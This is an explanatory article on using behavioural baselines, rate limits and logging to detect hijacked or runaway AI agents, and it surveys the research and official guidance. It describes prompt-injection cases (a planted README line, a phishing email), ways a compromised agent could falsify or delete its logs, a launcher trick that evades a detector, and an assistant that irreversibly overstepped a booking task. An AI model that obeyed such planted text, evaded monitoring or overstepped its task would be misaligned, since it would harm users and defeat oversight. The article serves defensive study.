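# Behavioural Baselines and Per-Agent Rate Limits for Detecting Anomalous AI Agents

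## What behavioural baselines and rate limits are for

Behavioural baselines and rate limits are safeguards for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps to complete a task. A baseline is a statistical description of how an agent behaves when nothing is wrong. Monitoring software compares the agent's current actions with the baseline and raises an alarm when they differ too much. A rate limit caps how many actions the agent may take in a given period. Security engineers used both on human users and ordinary programs long before language models existed, and much of the case for applying them to agents is based on that history.

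### Agents, and two ways they go wrong

An agent can send mail, edit files or change a booking, whereas a chatbot without tools can only return text. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) counts a system as this kind of agent if it takes input from its surroundings, plans and carries out sequences of actions, calls outside tools or code, and updates its state or memory based on the results.

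A tool call is an action that an agent takes through an outside function, such as reading a customer record or sending an email. The model writes the tool's name and arguments (for an email, the recipient and the text), and the software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads before choosing again. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, describes a loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the state, which repeats until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. A session is one run of an agent on one task, from first instruction to finish, and its trace is the ordered record of its tool calls, with their arguments and results. If a user tells an agent to send a client the March invoice, the trace may have three entries: a file search, a lookup of the client's contact details, and an email with the file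 attached. A trace contains both metadata, meaning which tools the agent called, when and how often, and content, meaning the arguments and results themselves.

A compromised agent is one whose actions an attacker steers. Attackers usually do this through text, because the model reads its instructions and its working material in the same stream and may mistake one for the other. In an example from Dehghantanha, a user asks a coding agent to find popular Python projects and set one up on the user's machine. An attacker has added a line to one project's README file, addressed to the AI, telling it to download and run a program from the attacker's site. The agent reads the README while doing the task and runs the program. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a phishing email containing instructions that cause an inbox-monitoring agent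 to download malware. In both cases, the attacker needs no stolen password because the agent acts with its own valid permissions. A system that checks only permissions would therefore not detect the attack.

A runaway agent goes wrong without an attacker. It either keeps acting without useful progress, such as by retrying a failing call all night, or acts beyond its task. Overreach can be subtler. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe and removed another customer from a waiting list. It did what the user wanted, but the user had not explicitly approved these actions and the assistant could not reverse them.

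### The idea behind each safeguard

A baseline lets an operator check whether an agent is acting as it usually does. Suppose a support agent reads between 20 and 40 customer records a day and has never used the export tool. One afternoon it reads 4,000 records and exports them. The operator can see that this is unusual even if nobody has seen the attack before or knows how the attacker got in. An agent's behavioural fingerprint is the set of measured habits that makes up its baseline or distinguishes it from other agents. The approach requires a period of clean history and an agent with regular habits.

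A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given period, whether or not they look suspicious, so it can limit damage even when detection fails. The natural place to enforce it is a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools that can record, delay or refuse each call. A common design is the token bucket, in which each action uses one permit and permits are refilled at a fixed rate. If a company lets its support agent send 30 emails an hour, an attacker who hijacks the agent and tries to write to 5,000 customers can send only 30 messages in the first hour, even if every one looks like ordinary correspondence. But a cap can't prevent harm from a single permitted action, such as sending one email with the customer database attached.

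Reaching a limit can also be a sign of unusual behaviour. If an operator sets the limit well above what the agent normally needs, any session that reaches it is unusual, so the limit also serves as a crude baseline for a single measurement. Guidance on agent costs from the cloud provider AWS recommends separate limits for each cycle of the agent's reasoning, each task and each day. The per-cycle limit is meant to catch runaway loops, and the per-day limit is meant to catch sustained high use that stays modest within any one task.

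### Origins in intrusion detection

The idea of a profile comes from Dorothy Denning, who set out a general model of intrusion detection in 1987. Her premise was that someone who breaks into a computer, or abuses legitimate access to it, will use it in abnormal ways. A system built on her model keeps a historical profile for each user, matches every new entry in the activity log with the right profile, updates the profile where necessary and reports anomalies. The model does not depend on the type of machine or the weakness the intruder exploited. Later systems of this kind adapted each profile slowly as the user's habits changed, and treated abrupt changes as suspect.

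Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied the idea to programs instead of people. They recorded system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as opening or reading a file. For each call in a normal run, they noted which calls followed it one place later, two places later, and so on up to a fixed distance *k*. The resulting table was the program's baseline. They then took a new trace, or recorded sequence of calls, and counted every pair of calls up to *k* places apart that the table did not contain. A trace of *L* calls can have at most *k*(*L* − (*k* + 1)/2) such mismatches. In their example, *L* is 8 and *k* is 3, so the maximum is 18. Changing one call in the normal trace produced 4 mismatches, or 22% of the maximum.

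They tested mainly on sendmail, a Unix mail program. They sent it 112 artificial messages, chosen to cover as many normal variations as possible, and traced over 1.5 million system calls. About 1,500 table entries described all of this behaviour, and almost nothing new appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls. Compared against this table in windows of eleven calls, normal runs of other programs had mismatch rates of 4.7% to 38%, so they could easily tell programs apart. Successful attacks on sendmail produced rates of 0.3% to 5.3%.

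Forrest and colleagues stressed that these results were preliminary. They report one typical trace for each attack and set no alarm threshold, so the experiment yields no false-alarm rate. Artificial messages may also be tidier than real mail. For a follow-up paper, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji collected normal behaviour both from artificial exercises and from programs in live use.

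Much of this carries over to agents. Tool calls take the place of system calls, and the trace serves the same purpose. Operators can still learn what is normal from normal runs, without a catalogue of known attacks. The central trade-off also remains. Forrest and colleagues wrote that too narrow a definition of normal produces many false alarms, while too broad a one tolerates some harmful activity. They studied only privileged programs, partly because such programs have a limited range of behaviour. This suggests that an agent with one job and a few tools will be easier to profile than a general assistant.

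The method worked well on ordinary programs for a reason that does not apply to agents. Forrest and colleagues expected stable sequences because most programs run the same unchanging code every time, with each system call at a set point in it. An agent's model chooses its steps anew each time, so two sessions with the same instruction can take different routes to the same result. An unfamiliar sequence is therefore weaker evidence of trouble in an agent than it was in sendmail. Profiling methods designed for human users are also less useful for agents. A clerk's login at three in the morning is worth checking, but an agent works at any hour, so the time of its activity alone is little evidence of a problem.

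Forrest and colleagues expected their monitoring of Unix programs to miss an intruder who used another person's account, because the programs would still run normally. They suggested that user profiles might cover this gap. The gap matters more for agents than it did for Unix programs because a compromised agent is very similar to that intruder. Its account is genuine and its tools work as designed, so any sign of the attack has to come from how the agent uses them.

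### Measuring a detector

Here, a detector is software that scores each session on how unusual it looks and flags those above a threshold. To illustrate the standard measures, suppose an operator runs a detector over 1,000 sessions and knows that 20 of them were bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad sessions | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

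Recall is the share of bad sessions that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad, here 15 of 64, or about 23%. Readers often confuse the last two. More than three quarters of the alarms in the table are false despite the 5% false positive rate, because harmless sessions far outnumber bad ones. Precision falls as bad sessions become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

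All three figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises recall but also lets in more false alarms. Researchers who want one number for the scoring itself often report the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad session above a random harmless one. Suppose two bad sessions score 9 and 4, and three harmless ones score 6, 3 and 1. The bad session has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 4 and 6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Because the AUROC covers every possible threshold, an operator can't tell from a good value how many false alarms to expect at the threshold in use.

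### Anomalous is not the same as harmful

The table depends on knowing which sessions were bad, and a baseline cannot show that. It measures how far an agent's behaviour is from its usual pattern, and plenty of harmless work is unusual. An accounts agent that normally handles a few invoices a day will look alarming when its owner asks for a summary of the whole year, because it will read hundreds of records, perhaps with a tool it has never used. Any new task, customer or tool can have this effect.

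The opposite case, an attack that looks like normal behaviour, is worse for the defender. Suppose that an agent emails a sales report to the same manager every evening, and an attacker persuades it to send the report to an outside address. The agent makes the same calls as usual, in the same number and order and at the same hour, and only the recipient argument differs. A baseline built only from metadata would not show the theft. A baseline that includes content might show that the recipient is new, if it tracks recipients.

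The size of a departure from the baseline is also a poor guide to its seriousness. In the 1996 sendmail experiment, Forrest and colleagues set up a forwarding loop, in which two mail accounts forward everything to each other. Such a loop can slow a machine down without any attacker, which makes it a rough counterpart to a runaway agent. The loop had a mismatch rate of 2.3%, while one of the real attacks, which let a remote user modify files on the machine, had a rate of 0.3%. A threshold of 1% would have caught the loop and missed the attack.

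### What official guidance recommends

National cyber agencies recommend monitoring in general terms. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, issued guidance on the careful adoption of AI agents in May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) summary of that guidance lists continuous monitoring, strict privilege controls and human oversight among the things that agent deployments need. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) a little more specifically recommended continuous monitoring of agents' behaviour, decisions and tool usage. An organisation could follow that advice with a baseline, but also with fixed rules or a person who reads logs.

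The best-known list of agent risks comes from OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes security guidance for software. OWASP (2025) credits input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) ranks goal hijacking first and rogue agents tenth, which roughly matches the split between compromised and runaway agents. The announcement ties most of the ten risks to an example but mentions neither baselines nor rate limits. The company LatticeFlow AI includes both in a set of controls arranged under OWASP's headings, which cover, in its own wording, deviations from an established baseline and a maximum invocation rate for each tool. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published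 an analysis of responses on agent security. OpenAI cites both in its security guidance for companies that deploy agents.

The incidents that Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite are good evidence that the threats are real, but they don't show how often a baseline would have detected the problem or how much harm a cap would have prevented. AWS's account of which limit catches which failure is a sensible design rationale, but it doesn't measure these effects either. Research has been slow to fill the gap. Hossain and colleagues reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025, in a preprint still under review, and found 3.9 papers on attacks for every one on defence. Only 4.7% of the papers dealt with weaknesses in the actions agents take, such as misuse of tools, which is where both safeguards operate. They add that journals and conferences favour positive findings, so the published figures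 for detection and mitigation may be too high.

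## Telling one agent from another and recording its actions

A baseline describes one agent's usual behaviour, and a rate limit caps how often one agent can act, so monitoring software has to identify which agent acted before it can apply either. If it assigns an action to the wrong agent, it compares the action with the wrong history and counts it towards the wrong limit.

Suppose an invoice agent makes about 40 tool calls a day, a research agent makes about 2,000, and both log in with the same credential. The log then holds a single stream of about 2,040 calls. If an attacker hijacks the invoice agent and it makes 400 calls, ten times its norm, the total rises by only 18%, which may be no more than the research agent's ordinary variation. A cap on the shared credential has to allow for the research agent's 2,000 calls, so it also lets the invoice agent make fifty times its normal number.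 And if the research agent gets stuck in a loop, it can use up the allowance and block the invoice agent.

### Shared credentials, sub-agents and borrowed accounts

Companies often give an agent a service account, a login for a program instead of a person. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), developers typically create long-lived credentials for these accounts, embed them in configuration files and attach standing permissions that nobody reviews. Agents make these problems worse because they choose their actions from material the developer never saw and can pass work to other agents. The paper proposes giving each agent its own identity document, valid for minutes and renewed automatically.

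An operator may know which agent acted but not on whose behalf. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that serve several people but whose logs don't record the person behind each task. It recommends giving every agent a persistent identifier linked to a named owner, and advises against running agents on shared credentials or their users' credentials.

When an agent borrows a user's account, every later log shows its actions as the person's own, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out. The agent then has no history of its own to compare with. Its pace also becomes part of the user's profile, so a thief who later uses the account at machine speed may look normal. OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, has a token exchange for this case that gives the agent a credential to act on the user's behalf. *AI Identity*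 (2026) describes a draft with a similar aim, whose credentials bind an agent to its human or organisational owner.

Sub-agents are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. If five of them work in parallel on the parent's credential, the log shows one agent working at five times its usual rate. If each has its own identity but no recorded link to the parent, each may look normal while the task as a whole reads far more data than anyone intended. Each may also get its own full rate limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a log format for calls between agents. It records the calling agent, the agent called, the permissions used, the outcome, and identifiers for the whole workflow and for the step that started the current one. Monitoring software can then count actions for each sub-agent or for the whole task.

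Inferring a program's parent from the programs currently running is less reliable than recording it. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used an AI coding agent to test a detector for unapproved agents. The detector correctly attributed one test program to the coding agent that had started it, but this was the wrong result for the experiment. They fixed the problem by starting each test through a small launcher that exits immediately, leaving no running ancestor to trace. An attacker could use the same method to hide where a program came from.

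*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for ways to trace each action to the agent that took it, the person or organisation it was acting for, and the permission it had. Official standards work towards this is still at an early stage. In a February concept paper, NIST (2026) asked for comments on identifying, authorising and auditing agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed project would examine ways to trace an action to the agent and then to the human who delegated the authority. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments received and still invites more.

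### What a usable record contains

The table shows one entry for a support agent that sends an email.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | support-agent-03 | Selects the right baseline and limit |
| Version | Model and settings as of 4 September | Helps to tell an update from a fault |
| User | The employee who gave the instruction | Shows on whose behalf the agent acted |
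| Task | Task 8812, started by task 8810 | Groups calls into a session and links sub-agents to their parent |
| Tool | Send email | Shows which actions the agent takes, and how often |
| Arguments | Recipient, text, attachment | Shows what the call would do |
| Result | Sent, refused or failed, with any data returned | Exposes repeated failures and text that may carry an attack |
| Time | 14:02:07 | Gives the order and rate of actions |

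Operators can easily forget to record an agent's version. A new model or a rewritten instruction can suddenly change an agent's behaviour, and without a version field in the log, the change looks like a compromise. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends including in every log entry an identifier cryptographically linked to the model version and the deployment's configuration.

Arguments and results are the most revealing fields and the most sensitive, since they may contain customers' names, messages and payment details. An operator can replace some values with hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from the original text. With a hashed email address, the operator can still check whether the agent has written to that recipient before, but would have to record separately whether the address is outside the company.

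### Logging inside the agent or at a gateway

The program that runs the agent can write the log itself. This gives the fullest view, including the user's instruction, the text the model read, any reasons it gave, and calls to local tools that never cross a network. But the log then depends on the program it is meant to check. *Five Primitives* makes this objection to safety checks inside the agent's own process, calling them the most common approach in practice and structurally the weakest, because the same failure can disable both the agent and the check. The objection applies equally to a log that the process writes.

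A gateway captures less, since it records only the calls that pass through it. An agent that can run commands on its machine may reach the same service by another route. The gateway also has to read the calls' arguments to be of much use because, as *Five Primitives* notes, permission to reach a payment service does not specify which payments the agent may make. The advantage is that a separate program keeps the record, and the agent has no ordinary means of editing it.

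What a compromised agent can falsify depends on its tools. An attacker who controls only the model's choices can't edit a log the surrounding program writes, but can influence every field the model fills in, such as a stated purpose. If the agent can also run code or change files on the machine that holds the log, the attacker may be able to delete entries, rewrite them or switch logging off. A gateway's log is much harder to falsify if the gateway takes the agent's identity from its credential rather than from a label in the request. The agent still chooses the arguments in its requests, so a gateway may accurately record an email with a misleading subject line.

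Keeping both logs gives an operator the context recorded by the agent and an independent check from the gateway. A call that appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's own suggests a fault or tampering on the agent's side.

### The AEBA draft

A common format would make all this easier for companies that run agents from several suppliers. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. It is an internet draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft was first published in April and revised in August, and the revision expires in February 2027. AEBA is an individual submission, not an adopted standard, and the IETF's page for the April version lists no publication stream and no responsible area director.

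An AEBA event describes one action and has ten mandatory fields: the format version, a unique event number, the agent, the host runtime (the environment in which the agent runs), the time, a sequence number, a hash of the agent's previous event, the event type, its category and a payload. In Sharif's example of a tool call, the payload contains the tool's name, its arguments, the duration and the outcome. There is no mandatory field for the user, the task or the agent's version, though separate deployment events record version changes. Implementers could add the user and the task to the payload, but without agreed field names two companies might do it differently, which would defeat part of the purpose of a common format.

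Every event carries a digital signature, and the receiving software must reject events without a valid one. Hashes and sequence numbers link the events into a chain, so anyone who deletes or edits an entry leaves a gap or a mismatch. The chain can't reveal actions that were never recorded, and a signature identifies who signed an event but doesn't prove that the event is true. Sharif allows either the agent or its host runtime to sign. A compromised agent with its own key could sign a false account of what it did. If the host signs instead, an attacker would have to take over the host as well. If someone steals the key, the draft relies on the baseline to detect the misuse.

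The draft also covers exchanging baselines, so that an agent working in several places can take its behavioural history with it. Analysis software keeps two baselines for each agent, with recommended windows of 24 hours and 90 days, and compares new events with both. A party that shares a baseline must sign it, state how long it is valid and name the agent or group of similar agents it describes. The August revision still leaves out the exact layout of a baseline record, which two parties would need to compute the same hash. The draft reports no tests, and its one completed attack example uses invented figures for a shopping agent.

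### Identifying an agent from outside

A website's owner can't see the tool calls of visiting agents and often has no credential to identify them by. Some agents sign their requests, but signing is voluntary. Behavioural fingerprints therefore have a second use: the owner can try to infer from them which agent is visiting, perhaps to block it or charge for access.

Researchers disagree about whether behaviour can identify an agent. *AI Identity* rejects the idea because the same instruction may produce different actions each time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a behavioural fingerprint as one of four layers of identity, alongside a fingerprint of the model, a cryptographic key and a record of who delegated authority. The behavioural fingerprint is meant to reveal when someone has secretly swapped the model. Two experiments with web agents suggest that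 behaviour can identify agents quite well, at least under controlled conditions.

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded typing, scrolling and mouse events. They ran seven browsing agents on it, 1,000 times each, split between booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks, producing 546 usable records. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser attributes such as screen size and fonts, 0.999 using behaviour, and 1.00 using both.

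The agents were identifiable by how their software operates a browser. Unlike people, none of them moved the mouse continuously between clicks. Skyvern, an open-source agent, inserts most of a long text at once and types only the last 20 characters, with a programmed gap of 10 milliseconds between keys. This helps to answer the objection about unpredictable agents, because the code that carries out a model's actions works in the same way even though the model may choose different actions each time.

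The classifier performed much worse on unfamiliar tasks when it used behaviour alone. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser attributes brought F1 back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. The classifier can also identify only the seven agents in the study. In a separate comparison, free bot controls from the web company Cloudflare fully blocked one of the seven, which probably identifies itself. This result is little evidence of how well Cloudflare's paid products work.

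In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested a system named MARK on six web agents, with 30 runs each. They compared the agents with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers, which ran 30 sessions each. MARK records signals from the opening exchange of an encrypted connection (TLS), the headers of each web request (HTTP), and behaviour in the browser, and it derives the timing of requests. Each round, the researchers trained the classifier on 29 runs and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was 76.7% with TLS signals, 82.0% with HTTP headers, 85.7% with timing, and 100% with behaviour or with all signals combined. Both 100% figures exclude the crawlers, which produced no behavioural data.

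The perfect score should be treated with caution, because no errors in 30 runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 10% for any one agent. The test pages also had unusual features, such as a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel, which only two of the six agents clicked. Four agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and the classifier used the list of pages visited as one of its signals. An ordinary website might not separate the agents so cleanly. The human visitors all used a laptop belonging to the research team, so the network signals that distinguished people from agents may partly have identified that laptop. Kang and colleagues did not test later versions of the agents or agents that try to disguise themselves. Identification was also less accurate early in a visit, with an F1 only a little above 0.6 after three requests.

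Both experiments identified kinds of agent, such as Skyvern, but neither tested whether a known agent had been compromised. Skyvern would presumably still type its last 20 characters at the same pace after being hijacked through a web page, because the attack changes the model's decisions, not the code that presses the keys. A site could therefore identify the agent correctly without learning anything about who was controlling it.

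### The behavioural twin

Canale and Soulis looked for agents that employees run on company computers without approval. They argue that every agent could have a "behavioural twin", a program that behaves identically but connects to a service unrelated to AI. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, so it will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about the twin.

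To test this, they wrote 12 synthetic agents and ran them on one Windows workstation alongside nine harmless workloads. A typical agent was a script that contacted a model provider every five seconds and sent a harmless command to a shell, the program that runs text commands. No model made any decisions. Three of the harmless workloads were twins that ran the same scripts but contacted services such as a public index of software packages instead of a model provider. The others included ordinary developer jobs, such as installing or compiling software.

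Canale and Soulis ran everything five times and compared two behavioural rules with their own tool, Agent Detector. The first rule flagged any script-running program that had a connection on the standard port for encrypted web traffic and had started a shell. The second applied the same test to all programs. The first rule caught 9 of the 12 agents and the second caught 10, but both also flagged all three twins and one software installation, so their precision was about 70%. Agent Detector also checks whether the remote service is a known AI provider. It caught all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads.

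Canale and Soulis acknowledge that those figures make Agent Detector look better than it is. They had corrected it after seeing earlier results on the same tests, and it caught two of the agents in only three of five runs. In a separate test, it missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay. For providers that share network addresses with other sites, it could recognise a connection only during the first few minutes. The experiment shows where each method fails, but it has too few cases to rank them.

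This result differs from FP-Agent's, in which behaviour identified agents almost perfectly, because the detectors measured different things. FP-Agent used 50 measurements of typing, scrolling and mouse movement, whereas the two rules checked only whether a program had a connection and a shell. Canale and Soulis accept that finer signals, such as the delay between a model's reply and the next command, might separate real agents from real scripts, but they leave that test to future work.

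The same applies to a known agent with a baseline, however much history the detector has. In the earlier example of the stolen sales report, the detector cannot tell the theft from the usual email unless the log includes the recipient.

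## Building a baseline of normal behaviour

To build a baseline from a log of tool calls, the operator has to decide which past sessions count as normal, turn each session into numbers, and summarise those numbers so that software can compare new sessions with them. These choices determine which attacks the baseline can reveal.

The example here is an invented support agent that answers customers' messages for an online shop. It is much busier than the support agent described earlier, running one session every five minutes, day and night, or 288 a day. Its four tools read a customer record, search the help articles, update a support ticket and send an email. It reads 8 customer records per session on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so in most sessions it reads between 5 and 11. Its log holds 500 past sessions.

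### From raw traces to a profile

The operator first chooses a period in which, as far as anyone knows, nothing went wrong. The support agent's 500 sessions cover less than 42 hours, too short a period to show how a weekend differs from a working week, or what happens during a sale. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent, or about 4,000 to 8,000 sessions for the support agent. This is a vendor's untested rule of thumb. The operator can't prove that nothing went wrong during the period, but can remove sessions linked to known incidents, or record the first baseline during a trial in which people check the agent's work.

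The next step is to compute features, the numbers that describe each session. Most can be computed from the gateway's log alone. *TraceAegis* (2025), for example, builds its profiles from tool calls that a gateway can record.

Grouping sessions by task makes the profile more precise. Suppose 400 of the support agent's sessions are routine questions, averaging 7 records, and 100 are complaints, averaging 12. The overall average is 8. If the standard deviation within each group is about 2.2, the overall standard deviation is about 3. If the agent reads 14 records for a routine question, that is 2 standard deviations above the overall average, but more than 3 above the average for routine questions. But each group has less data, and a task with only ten past sessions has hardly any baseline.

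The operator then summarises each feature, usually by its mean and standard deviation. For values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the mean is *m* = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)/*n*, and the standard deviation is √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)²/(*n* − 1)]. With 500 sessions, the average number of records is quite precise, with a standard error of 3/√500, or about 0.13. Extreme percentiles are much less certain. Only five sessions lie above the 99th percentile, so a few unusual ones can move it a long way. Percentiles are still worth keeping because the mean and standard deviation poorly describe skewed data such as counts, which can't fall below zero but are sometimes very high.

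Finally, the operator schedules updates to the baseline. AWS suggests a rolling window that moves forward weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones.

### The main features

In this example, the support agent makes 12 calls in three minutes. It reads six customer records, searches the help articles, reads two more records, searches again, updates the ticket and emails the customer.

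| Feature | Formula | Value in this session |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-use frequency | Calls to one tool ÷ all calls | Reads 0.67, searches 0.17, updates 0.08, emails 0.08 |
| Session length | *L* = number of tool calls | 12 |
| Call rate | *L* ÷ duration in minutes | 4 per minute |
| Data volume | Sum of the sizes of all results | 26 KB, if a record is 2 KB and a search returns 5 KB |
| New destinations | Number of recipients or sites that do not occur in the baseline | 1, if this customer has never written before |
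| Transition from tool *a* to tool *b* | Times *b* directly follows *a* ÷ times any call follows *a* | Read to read 0.75, read to search 0.25 |

Each feature can miss changes that another captures. If the agent made ten times as many calls to every tool, its relative tool-use frequencies would stay the same and only its session length would change. A single call may return one record or the whole customer database, so the number of calls is a poor measure of how much data the agent obtained.

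Some features also need adapting to the agent's job. The support agent writes to new people all day, so its operator could replace the count of new recipients with a count of emails to addresses that don't belong to the customer on the ticket.

Researchers often use many more features. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, computed 51 for each session: 10 for timing, 15 for sequence, 12 for tool use and 14 for data flow. Many features of this kind overlap. A session with more reads is usually also longer, slower and more expensive, so unusual values for all four features may reflect a single anomaly.

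### AgentAssay's fingerprint

A formal version of such a profile comes from Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, which defines a behavioural fingerprint as a list of numbers computed from one trace. The trace here includes the model's reasoning steps and its final answer as well as its tool calls. The fingerprint has six parts:

- Tool use: **u**, the share of steps that call each tool.
- Structure: *L*, the number of steps; *D*, the deepest nesting of one tool call inside another; and *B*, the number of distinct branches in the reasoning.
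- Output: *ℓ*, the length of the final answer, and *κ*, a score from 0 to 1 for its complexity.
- Reasoning pattern: **w**, the shares of steps that reason, call a tool or respond.
- Errors: *e*, which is 1 if any step failed and 0 otherwise, and *ρ*, the share of failed steps that a successful step followed.
- Efficiency: *C*, the total cost, and *C*/*L*, the average cost per step.

Bhardwaj gives the length of the list as the number of tools plus the number of action types plus seven, but the definition contains nine single-number features. For the support agent, which has four tools and three action types, the formula gives 14 numbers and the definition gives 16. The software uses a fixed length of 14 instead of calculating it.

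Because features overlap, the fingerprint contains fewer independent measurements than features. Bhardwaj estimates how many with principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with uncorrelated combinations of them. The effective dimension is the smallest number of combinations that together account for at least 95% of the variation between sessions. In experiments Bhardwaj calls preliminary, agents with 20 to 40 features had an effective dimension of 3 to 8. If this holds more widely, a detector could work with only a few numbers per session. But the result depends on how the features are scaled, because a token count in the hundreds can outweigh a share between 0 and 1.

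Bhardwaj built the fingerprint for regression testing, which checks whether a new version of a program behaves worse than the old one. The method compares a batch of sessions from each version using Hotelling's *T*² statistic:

*T*² = [*n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)] × (**f**₁ − **f**₂)ᵀ **S**⁻¹ (**f**₁ − **f**₂)

*n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of sessions in the two batches, **f**₁ and **f**₂ are their average fingerprints, and **S** describes how the features normally vary and move together. Dividing by **S** gives more weight to a change in a feature that is usually steady. The test can show that two batches differ on average, but an operator looking for a hijack needs to know whether a particular session is abnormal.

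Bhardwaj's main result, from four models in shopping, customer support and coding scenarios, is a detection power of 86%, compared with 0% for a test that checks only whether the agent passed its task. The agents passed every task, and Bhardwaj did not deliberately introduce any faults. The 86% is therefore how often the test reported a difference, and without known faults nobody can tell how many of those differences mattered. Bhardwaj did not test attacks, and leaves continuous monitoring of live agents to future work.

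The fingerprint also does not record destinations, the amount of data the tools return or the order of the calls, so it would probably miss the earlier theft of the sales report.

### How regular agents are

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how much agents' behaviour varies when they repeat the same task. Six models each did 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times per task, producing 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the model.

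Yagubyan used edit distance to compare the order of tools in each pair of runs. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. The similarity is 1 minus this distance divided by the length of the longer sequence. If an agent reads, searches and emails in one run, and reads, searches twice and emails in another, the distance is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The average similarity over all tasks was 0.87. Arguments varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69, but this measure counts even "Alice" and "alice" as different.

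Vague instructions made the agents less regular. On deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as helping someone prepare for tomorrow's meetings, tool similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.79 and argument overlap from 0.72 to 0.52. Regularity also varied by model. Llama 3.3 70B had a tool similarity of 0.71, while the other five models had between 0.87 and 0.92. In another experiment with 8,000 runs, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found an average of 2.3 distinct action sequences per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

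Irregular runs were also more likely to fail. When Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task by tool similarity, the more consistent half succeeded 90% of the time and the other half 61%. Variation in arguments had no clear link with success. An unusual order of tools may therefore be worth investigating even when there is no attacker, but a baseline that flags every rephrased search will mostly produce noise. These figures are probably close to a best case, because they all come from identical tasks, while the support agent deals with a different customer each time.

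*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) examined how predictable agents are across different tasks. It used public records of ten coding agents working on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, with roughly 280 to 500 tasks per agent. Oderinwale translated each record into a common vocabulary of actions, such as reading a file or running a test. He then trained a model to predict the next action on four fifths of the tasks and tested it on the rest, so it could not succeed by memorising a particular problem.

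| Agent software and model | Correct predictions | Naive guess |
|---|---|---|
| Agentless, Claude 3.5 | 82% | 31% |
| Moatless, DeepSeek-V3 | 73% | 65% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 | 61% | 51% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4o | 60% | 27% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4 | 57% | 20% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 | 54% | 23% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 | 50% | 18% |
| DARS, DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 30% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus | 46% | 13% |

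Much of an agent's regularity can come from the software around the model. Agentless and SWE-agent both use Claude 3.5, but Agentless's next action was predictable 82% of the time because it takes the model through a fixed workflow, compared with 50% for SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own route. High accuracy alone can mislead, however. Predictions of the Claude 4 agent's next action were 61% accurate, but a naive guess was already right 51% of the time, probably because the agent so often read one file after another.

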